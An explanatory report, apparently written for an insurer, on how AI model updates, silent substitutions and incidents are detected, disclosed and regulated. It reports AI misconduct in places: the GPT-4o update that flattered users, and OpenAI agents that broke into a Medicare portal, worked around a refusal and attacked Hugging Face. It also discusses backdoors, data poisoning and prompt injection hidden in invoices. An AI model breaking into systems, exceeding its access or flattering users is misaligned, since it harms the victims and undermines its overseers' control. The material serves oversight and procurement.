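OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed that model in June, August and October 2026, and it recommends other models for business use. Google pointed its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview model in January 2026 and to a finished one in May. An application using this alias therefore ran on a preview model for about four months without anyone editing its code.

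A buyer can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names between those two releases.

Pinning a model snapshot also does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model name, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each token. It says that if a stable model starts behaving differently, such a change is the most likely cause.

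In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, three days after releasing them. It kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was an improvement, but if a buyer had tested either model on photographed invoices in those three days, the results would have been out of date.

### What providers promised in late 2026

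Most written promises concern retirement. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and says exact dates will follow "with advance notice", but states no minimum. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that hosts other developers' models, sends an email 14 days before retirement.

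| Provider | Notice before retirement | Exceptions and variations | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants; previews may get about 2 weeks; less if safety or compliance requires it | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed hosting set their own dates | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | No stated minimum | Listed dates are the earliest possible | They fail, or go to another model |
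| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's dates for commercial models | They fail |

The dates providers set don't always match these policies. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, three months apart. Neither model is a preview, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. GPT-5 got the full six months' notice.

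Google has gone further and redirected requests from one model to another. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, eight weeks later, it announced that the model was deprecated and that requests for it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who had chosen a specific numbered model therefore received a different one under the old name. The change log contains no earlier warning, though Google may have sent one by email.

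The older Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted longer but ended in a similar way. On 18 September, Google said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Google gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash and were charged at that model's prices, and the new model did not accept some of the old settings.

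A failed request may be better for a buyer than a rerouted one. If the insurer's assistant stops working, handlers read the claim files themselves for a few days. If the host reroutes its requests to another model, they go on trusting summaries from a model that nobody at the insurer has tested. Whether requests fail or are rerouted can depend on which service a customer uses. Google's *model versions*, written for its business cloud platform, says that requests for a retired model typically return an error. Many APIs include the model's name in each reply. The insurer's software could record that name and stop if it changes, although this would catch only rerouting that the provider doesn't try to hide.

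Change logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and OpenAI and Google publish their dated entries among dozens of notices about prices and new features. OpenAI also lets a program look up each model's shutdown date. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms not to rely on an email. Any warning would go to the insurer's supplier or host, and the insurer would hear of it only if the contract obliged them to pass it on.

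The insurer has one advantage: its assistant is built on an open-weight model, and the supplier has the finished model file. If the host stops serving the model, the supplier can take the file elsewhere. A supplier that had fine-tuned a closed model would have less freedom. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training jobs on its self-service platform.

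The notice the insurer needs depends on how long it takes to repeat its acceptance test. If the test takes six weeks, including the time to grade summaries, 60 days' notice leaves 18 days to fix any problem. With 14 days' notice, the insurer would have to use an untested model or go without one.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of the model flattering them and endorsing obviously bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had made several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change seemed helpful by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

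The update had passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. On 27 April it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

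By the definition above, ChatGPT's users received three updates in four days: new weights, a new system prompt and then the old weights again. OpenAI did not announce the first prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even subtle ChatGPT updates from then on.

The GPT-4o update to ChatGPT is a good argument against contracts that require notice only of "material" changes. The people who make a change also decide whether it is material, and in this case they were wrong even after a good deal of testing. A company that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API should have been unaffected, because the update was for ChatGPT.

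### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults, none of them in the weights, and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first was a routing error. From 5 August some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again.

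The second fault, a server misconfiguration, began on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processors. Under some conditions, the bug made the software drop the most probable token.

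Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and nothing suggests it did so in this case. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed contradictory.

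If the insurer had been a customer, its snapshot would have stayed the same, and no provider could have warned it because nobody knew about the faults. Only testing could have helped, and some of the most useful tests are very simple. A program that counts non-Latin characters in English summaries would have caught the second fault with little effort, but the first would have been much harder to detect.

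### Comparing pass rates

The insurer's most obvious test is to send the assistant a set of claims every so often and see whether the share of acceptable summaries has fallen. Suppose it was 92% at acceptance and is now 86%. If each round used n separate claims, the usual measure of whether chance could explain the drop is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2 p̄ (1 − p̄) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and p̄ is their average. With 200 claims per round, z is about 1.9. An unchanged assistant would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 18 comparisons, so the insurer has a reason to look further but not much of a case to put to its supplier. With 1,000 claims per round, z is about 4.3, which chance would produce less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

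The insurer can get a better answer from 200 claims by using the same ones in both rounds. Claims differ in difficulty, and with separate sets the second may simply contain harder ones. With a single set, the insurer can count only the claims whose result changed, as it did with refusals in the acceptance test. Suppose 14 summaries that used to pass now fail and two that used to fail now pass. The pass rate has still fallen from 92% to 86%, but the paired version of the test gives

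z = (14 − 2) / √(14 + 2) = 3.0

An exact calculation shows that an unchanged assistant would produce a split this uneven about once in 240 comparisons.

The gain depends on the assistant being fairly consistent. If its result on each claim were unrelated to its earlier result, about 40 claims would change instead of 16, and z would drop back to 1.9. The insurer should therefore run the set twice on the day of acceptance to learn how many results change when the assistant itself has not changed. Reused claims are no longer private, so a mix of old and new claims is probably the best compromise.

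Frequent testing creates false alarms. If the insurer tests every week and reacts to any result that chance would produce 5% of the time or less, it should expect two or three false alarms a year. It could lower that threshold to 0.1%, or respond to an alarm only by running a larger test.

A pass rate is a poor way to find a fault that affects few requests. Suppose misrouted requests fail 16% of the time instead of 8%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.06 percentage points, which no realistic test could detect. Even if 16% are misrouted, as in Anthropic's worst hour, it falls by only 1.3 points. With 1,000 separate claims per round, that gives a z-score of about 1, too low to distinguish the drop from chance.

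Sending the prompts is cheap. An 80-page claim file might be 40,000 tokens long. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Sol, processing 1,000 such files and generating a short summary of each would cost about $85. But grading the summaries at ten minutes each would take one person more than four weeks of full-time work, so the insurer has a good reason to look for tests that need no grading.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs come from one model

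*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that ignores quality. It asks whether two collections of text could have come from the same model, which statisticians call a two-sample test. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects several replies to each from a reference, such as a copy of the weights on the tester's own machine.
2. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the API, under the same settings.
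3. A formula measures how different the two collections are.
4. The tester mixes the replies to each prompt together, splits them at random into two new collections, and measures the difference again. After many repetitions, the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one shows whether chance could explain it.

The formula is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two replies are. The kernel that Gao and colleagues recommend counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or token, and gives zero to replies to different prompts. If y and y′ are random replies from the reference, and z and z′ from the API, then

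MMD² = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

MMD² is zero when the two sources give each reply equally often, and positive when replies resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. In the simplest case, each reply is one word, either "covered" or "excluded". The reference writes "covered" 93% of the time and the API 61%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.870, two API replies with probability 0.524, and one of each with probability 0.595, so MMD² is about 0.205.

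The test detected the median distortion 77.4% of the time, with an average of ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The distortions included compression, watermarking and further training. Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the replies differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

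These figures show that customers could tell little from a model's name alone about what they would get. They aren't evidence that a third of hosts cheat, because the test can't distinguish a dishonest substitution from a compressed copy that the host disclosed, or from a mistake in the chat template. The figures are also more than two years old.

A round of the test with 25 prompts, ten replies to each and 50 tokens per reply produces 12,500 tokens, which costs about 13 cents at GPT-6 Sol's price. The insurer also needs a reference to compare the replies with. It can download the base model, but that won't serve as the reference because the assistant is supposed to differ from it. The insurer could instead save a large batch of the assistant's replies on the day of acceptance and compare later replies with those. This would reveal a change since acceptance but not whether the host was serving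 the right model on that day, so the supplier should also generate a batch from its own copy.

### Tracking token probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that changes are much easier to detect when an API returns token probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs, because replies reveal those probabilities only crudely. The tester repeatedly sends a very short prompt, asks for one token, and records the logprob of each likely token. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests because the order of the arithmetic depends on what else the server is processing. The tester averages over many requests to remove most of this noise, then compares the averages with earlier ones.

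According to Chauvin and colleagues, this method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. A host or supplier could run it every hour.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a way to detect model changes through APIs that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness), a model nearly always picks the more probable token, so even a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice. The paper reports that this works about as well as the best methods based on logprobs, at a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only tests.

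Both methods need controls that the largest providers are withdrawing. GPT-6 Astra supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July. The providers probably had reasons unrelated to change detection, but their customers have lost the cheapest ways to notice a change. The software that hosts use to run open-weight models can usually supply both logprobs and a custom temperature, so the insurer can ask for them in its contract.

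### When the host tries to hide a substitution

All of these tests become weaker if the host is dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods against a provider that evades them. Tests that used only text were unreliable at detecting compressed copies and random substitution, where the provider sends only some of the requests to a cheaper model. Logprobs gave stronger evidence when the API returned them.

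Random substitution is hard to detect because MMD² falls faster than the host's saving. If a host randomly sends a share q of requests to a cheaper model, its saving and the MMD are both multiplied by q, but MMD² is multiplied by q². In the one-word example, MMD² is 0.205 when every request goes to the other model and 0.002 when one in ten does. At that rate the host still keeps a tenth of the saving, but a tester would need far more replies to distinguish the difference from chance.

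Few real customers send the same 25 prompts ten times each, so a provider could also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by taking a single reply to each of many ordinary prompts. The tester generates many replies to each prompt on a trusted copy, scores these and the API's reply by how typical they are of that model, and notes where the API's reply ranks. If the API serves the same model, its replies should rank high, low and in the middle equally often, so bunching at one end indicates a difference. The insurer could apply this test to real claims, but would need help from its supplier, which has the trusted copy.

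Some unofficial resellers do seem to replace the advertised model outright. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to resell access to well-known models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. It identified 17 that had been used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them. Nearly 46% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model. An established cloud company has more to lose than these resellers, so the insurer shouldn't assume a similar rate for its own host. It should ask whether its supplier buys capacity from the host directly or through an intermediary.

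### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Output tests infer which model is running from what it writes. Attestation provides more direct evidence, a statement signed by the hardware. It works like this:

1. The host loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and its memory that encryption hides even from the host's own administrators.
2. The chip hashes the software it loads. That software hashes the weights, and ideally the chat template and system prompt too.
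3. The buyer sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The buyer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those it recorded at acceptance.

The buyer's software must also send its claims over a connection that ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise the host could provide an attestation for one machine and answer the claims from another.

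In a 2024 benchmark on NVIDIA's H100 processors, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. NVIDIA claims that its later Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with protection as without it. Someone also has to set up the system and update the expected hashes after every legitimate change, and this work will probably cost the insurer's supplier more than the lost speed.

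Attestation has a serious weakness when the host is the suspect. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from machines with Intel and AMD protection and could then forge attestations, including ones that NVIDIA's protected mode relies on. The attack needs physical access to the server, which chip makers generally exclude from their security promises, but the insurer's host has that access because it owns the building. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless host or a remote intruder, but less well against a host willing to open its own machines.

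A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't rely on trusted hardware. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, and produces with each reply a proof that those weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving all of an insurer's 200,000 summaries a year would keep about six processors running continuously, and real claim files are longer than the inputs in that experiment. Later systems are probably faster. A buyer could also demand proofs for only a random sample of replies, chosen after the host has sent them, so that the host can't know in advance which ones it will have to prove.

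TOPLOC, a method published in 2025 by researchers at the company Prime Intellect, uses fewer resources. The host saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A checker with the same weights processes the finished text and compares its own activity with the fingerprint. In the researchers' tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. The method requires someone other than the host to have the weights. The insurer's supplier has them, so it could check the host this way, but the insurer would still have to trust the supplier.

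### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

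A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 covers updates in more detail. Developers that sign its transparency chapter agree to revise a model's documentation when they release a new version, and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to answer requests for further information from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused to.

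These rules give the insurer little because they protect companies that build a model into a product. In this chain, the supplier does that and the insurer only uses the product. The supplier may have no rights under Article 53 either, because the Act exempts models released with public weights under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The supplier is also unlikely to owe such documentation itself, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even where Article 53 applies in full, it requires current documents but not advance warning, so a developer could change a model and update the documents the same day.

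US regulation of medical devices offers a better model. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers have a predetermined change control plan authorised with the device, then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how each will be developed and tested, and their possible benefits and risks.

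The insurer's supplier is not obliged to write such a plan, but the contract could require one. The plan might allow the supplier to retrain the assistant every quarter on new claims and to reword the system prompt, provided that each new version passes the original acceptance test and the insurer receives the results 30 days before release. A new base model, a different host or stronger compression would fall outside the plan and need the insurer's approval. The plan would also set a deadline for restoring the previous version if something goes wrong.

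The supplier can make these promises because it has the weights and decides when to replace them. A supplier that depended on a hosted closed model could not confidently promise 30 days. On 1 December 2026, for example, Google announced that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to another model from 15 December, according to Releasebot. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon seven weeks earlier as its most capable model.

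## Incident notification

A change control plan covers the changes the supplier intends to make to the assistant. The insurer also needs to hear about unplanned events, such as a researcher finding a backdoor in the base model. The law rarely entitles a model's buyer to this information, so the contract has to specify what counts as an incident, who reports it and how quickly.

### What counts as an incident

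For a model buyer, an incident is an event that harms somebody through a model the buyer uses, or undermines an earlier assurance about the model's integrity or security. This is wider than the usual legal meaning. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers only cases where an AI system has led to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The insurer would want to hear of a problem before it became that serious.

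An update can be harmless, but some events are both updates and incidents, such as the serving faults that made some of Claude's replies wrong in 2025.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. If the supplier learns that the assistant follows instructions hidden in repair invoices, it has found a vulnerability. If a claimant uses such instructions to get a payout, the insurer has an incident. A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not, for example because the supplier found poisoned sample claims the day before it was due to train on them.

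Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a researcher finds a backdoor in the insurer's base model that nobody is known to have triggered. By the EU definition this is not a serious incident, because nobody has come to harm. For the insurer it is an incident, because somebody tampered with the model and any assurance that it contained no planted behaviour was false. The supplier should notify the insurer before running tests, even if it believes its own fine-tuning removed the backdoor, because backdoors have often survived further training in experiments.

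Theft of the supplier's fine-tuned weights is an incident even if the assistant keeps working as before. The thief can search the weights for inputs that mislead the assistant without querying the host, and may be able to extract details of the sample claims that the model memorised. The host should also compare hashes, in case the thief replaced the file. None of this applies to the base model, which anyone can download.

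A poisoned dataset may come to light long after a model's release. Suppose an attacker altered a public dataset in March and the developer finds out in September. If the developer downloaded its copy in February, the event is a near miss. If it downloaded the data in April and trained on it, the insurer has an incident, even though nobody can yet say what the model learned. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, so the problem shouldn't be dismissed because only a tiny share of pages was altered. A developer with no record of which copy it used should report a suspected incident.

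Finally, another customer may report harmful behaviour. Suppose a rival insurer refused a claim because its copy of the assistant had invented an earlier claim. If the rival's own system prompt caused the error, other customers are not affected. If the supplier can reproduce the error on the version it sells to everyone, it is an incident for all its customers, because the same error may already be in summaries that nobody has questioned. The supplier can describe the behaviour without naming the rival.

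### Who has to report, and to whom

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds specific deadlines. The two American laws in the table below have almost identical definitions but different deadlines. The last row covers the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025.

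| Rule | Who must report | To whom | What event | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
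| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
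| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| DORA | Financial companies, including most insurers | Their financial supervisor | Major incident affecting computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |

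*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but an amending law has since postponed the EU's high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally be in force, but it seems to have little to apply to until the other rules start. The insurer's assistant would probably fall outside Article 73 anyway, because the list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance and does not mention summaries of motor and home claims.

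The American laws are narrower still. SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
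- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody was hurt. The EU code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

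The insurer's supplier and host do not have to report incidents under the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models or build applications on them. If the base model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, its developer does not have to report either. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to.

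### Whether customers have to be told

Articles 55 and 73, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports to authorities, but none requires a developer to tell its customers. Under the code of practice, developers also agree to help users and companies that build on their models report incidents to the developer, but they do not agree to pass incident reports on to those companies.

The insurer can't expect to get the information from the authorities. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions legislators receive may have trade secrets removed. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains a similar exemption. Both states will publish annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so they are unlikely to identify a base model.

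A few other rules do require notice to a customer. Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the organisations using it if the system breaks the Act's requirements and the provider has to correct or withdraw it. EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for another organisation to report a data breach to that organisation without undue delay. This duty would cover stolen claim files but not a backdoor.

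DORA requires an insurer's contract with a technology supplier to include reporting obligations if the supplier supports a critical or important function. The insurer must also tell its clients about any major incident that affects their financial interests. DORA does not specify which model problems the supplier should report, so the contract needs to define them. A definition copied from SB 53 would exclude all four hard cases above unless somebody had died or been injured.

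### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The dates below are in Australian time; it was still 18 June in California when the breach happened.

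| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
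| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |

The breach went undetected for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because it was reviewing its agents' past activity after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian government had not noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. A notification deadline would not have shortened this period, because such deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

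A deadline could have shortened the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Under the EU code's five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, but it is doubtful whether an intrusion that officials rated as low-impact would count as a serious breach under the code.

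OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The insurer's contract should name a person or a monitored address at each company, and require a phone call if nobody acknowledges the message within a few hours.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, dates the attack to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face therefore had to start responding without knowing who the intruder was.

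The two cases suggest that a supplier's promise to report incidents is of little use if the supplier has no good way of finding them. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. The insurer's supplier could not afford that, but it can keep logs for long enough to investigate a problem that surfaces months later. The insurer should ask how long the supplier keeps them.

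Neither case involved a notice to a model's buyers. Services Australia and Hugging Face were victims of OpenAI's agents, and they heard from OpenAI or investigated for themselves. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so OpenAI's customers were not using the same product. Even so, a company about to give an OpenAI agent access to its systems would have wanted to know that a related agent had worked around a refusal. It would probably have learned this from the Australian prime minister's press conference on 24 September.

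A victim may also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. This is understandable while staff are still repairing a system, but a similar agreement between a supplier and one customer could leave the supplier's other customers uninformed. The insurer's contract should therefore require the supplier to report the problem with the model even if it can't name the affected customer.

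### How deadlines add up

A notice that passes through several companies can be very late without anyone missing a deadline. Suppose the developer of the insurer's base model discovers a backdoor. It doesn't know who has downloaded the weights, so all it can do is publish a warning. The time limits here are invented:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The developer investigates and publishes a warning | 15 days | 15 |
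| The supplier sees the warning, because it checks once a week | 7 days | 22 |
| The supplier works out whether the assistant is affected and tells the host | 5 days | 27 |
| The host identifies the customers using that version and tells the insurer | 3 days | 30 |
| The insurer's staff read the message after a weekend | 2 days | 32 |

If the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year, the assistant will have summarised about 17,500 of them since the developer's discovery. The insurer can't shorten the first step, because it has no contract with the developer. It can require the supplier to check for warnings every day and to contact the insurer directly within another day, even if the supplier doesn't yet know whether the assistant is affected. The insurer's staff would then read the message by day 19, after the assistant has summarised about 10,400 claims. Some of these early warnings will be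 false alarms, but a false alarm does the insurer much less harm than two more weeks of unreliable summaries.

The contract also has to specify when the notification period starts. If it starts only when the supplier has confirmed an incident, the supplier can postpone it by continuing to investigate. New York's law avoids this problem by starting its 72 hours as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The insurer could use the same wording and add that a public warning from the base model's developer starts the period, whether or not the supplier has read it.

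### What a useful notice contains

A notice should enable the insurer to find the affected claims and decide what to do with the assistant in the meantime. It may also have to support the insurer's own report to its supervisor, which DORA can require within a day. The examples below concern the supplier's dishonest employee, who trained the assistant to hide signs of fraud:

| Item | Too vague | Useful |
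|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Some recent versions | Versions 2.1 and 2.2, with their hashes; version 2.0 predates the altered training data |
| Dates | Recently | In use since 4 May, discovered on 9 June, not yet fixed |
| Effect | Summaries may be less complete | Signs of fraud are missing when the file contains a certain reference number |
| Evidence | No evidence of misuse | The supplier searched the logs from 20 May and has none from before that date |
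| Interim measures | The supplier is working on a solution | Go back to version 2.0, or have handlers read every file in full |

The line on evidence is the easiest to misread, because a supplier that "found no evidence" of harm can have searched thoroughly or kept no logs. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was fairly good in this respect. It explained how the agent had got in and what it had read, and offered supporting evidence. A week after seeing the email, the agency's staff were still reviewing their own logs to check whether the agent had done anything else.

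A supplier may hesitate to reveal a backdoor's trigger, because anyone who knows it can use it. But the insurer needs the trigger, in this case a reference number, to search its archive for affected claims. The supplier should send it separately from the notice to a few named people, who can run the search without telling every claims handler. The insurer also has to record which version of the assistant wrote each summary, or it won't be able to use the version numbers in the notice.

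Article 73 lets providers submit an incomplete initial report and finish it later. Developers that follow the EU code must update their reports at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Four weeks is too long for an insurer that decides each morning whether to use the assistant, so its contract might require an update every two working days until the supplier has identified the cause.

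The European Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A supplier could start from it but would need to add the hashes and the interim measures.

### Shared databases

Buyers can use public databases to learn about incidents that their supplier has missed or not reported. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases that people submit, mostly from news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. The OECD has also developed a common format for incident reports, and the European Commission wants its own reporting rules to align with both projects. These databases show what tends to go wrong with a type of product, but they are less likely to include a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because there would be little news to report.

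Security specialists have separate collections. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and runs a scheme in which companies share anonymised incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in particular models and datasets. The much older CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so that companies can check automatically whether they use the affected program. The list covers flaws in the software that loads or serves a model, but it is poorly suited to behaviour trained into the weights because it was designed for program code.

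California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A buyer who suspects an incident can use the portal but can't search it for other people's reports.

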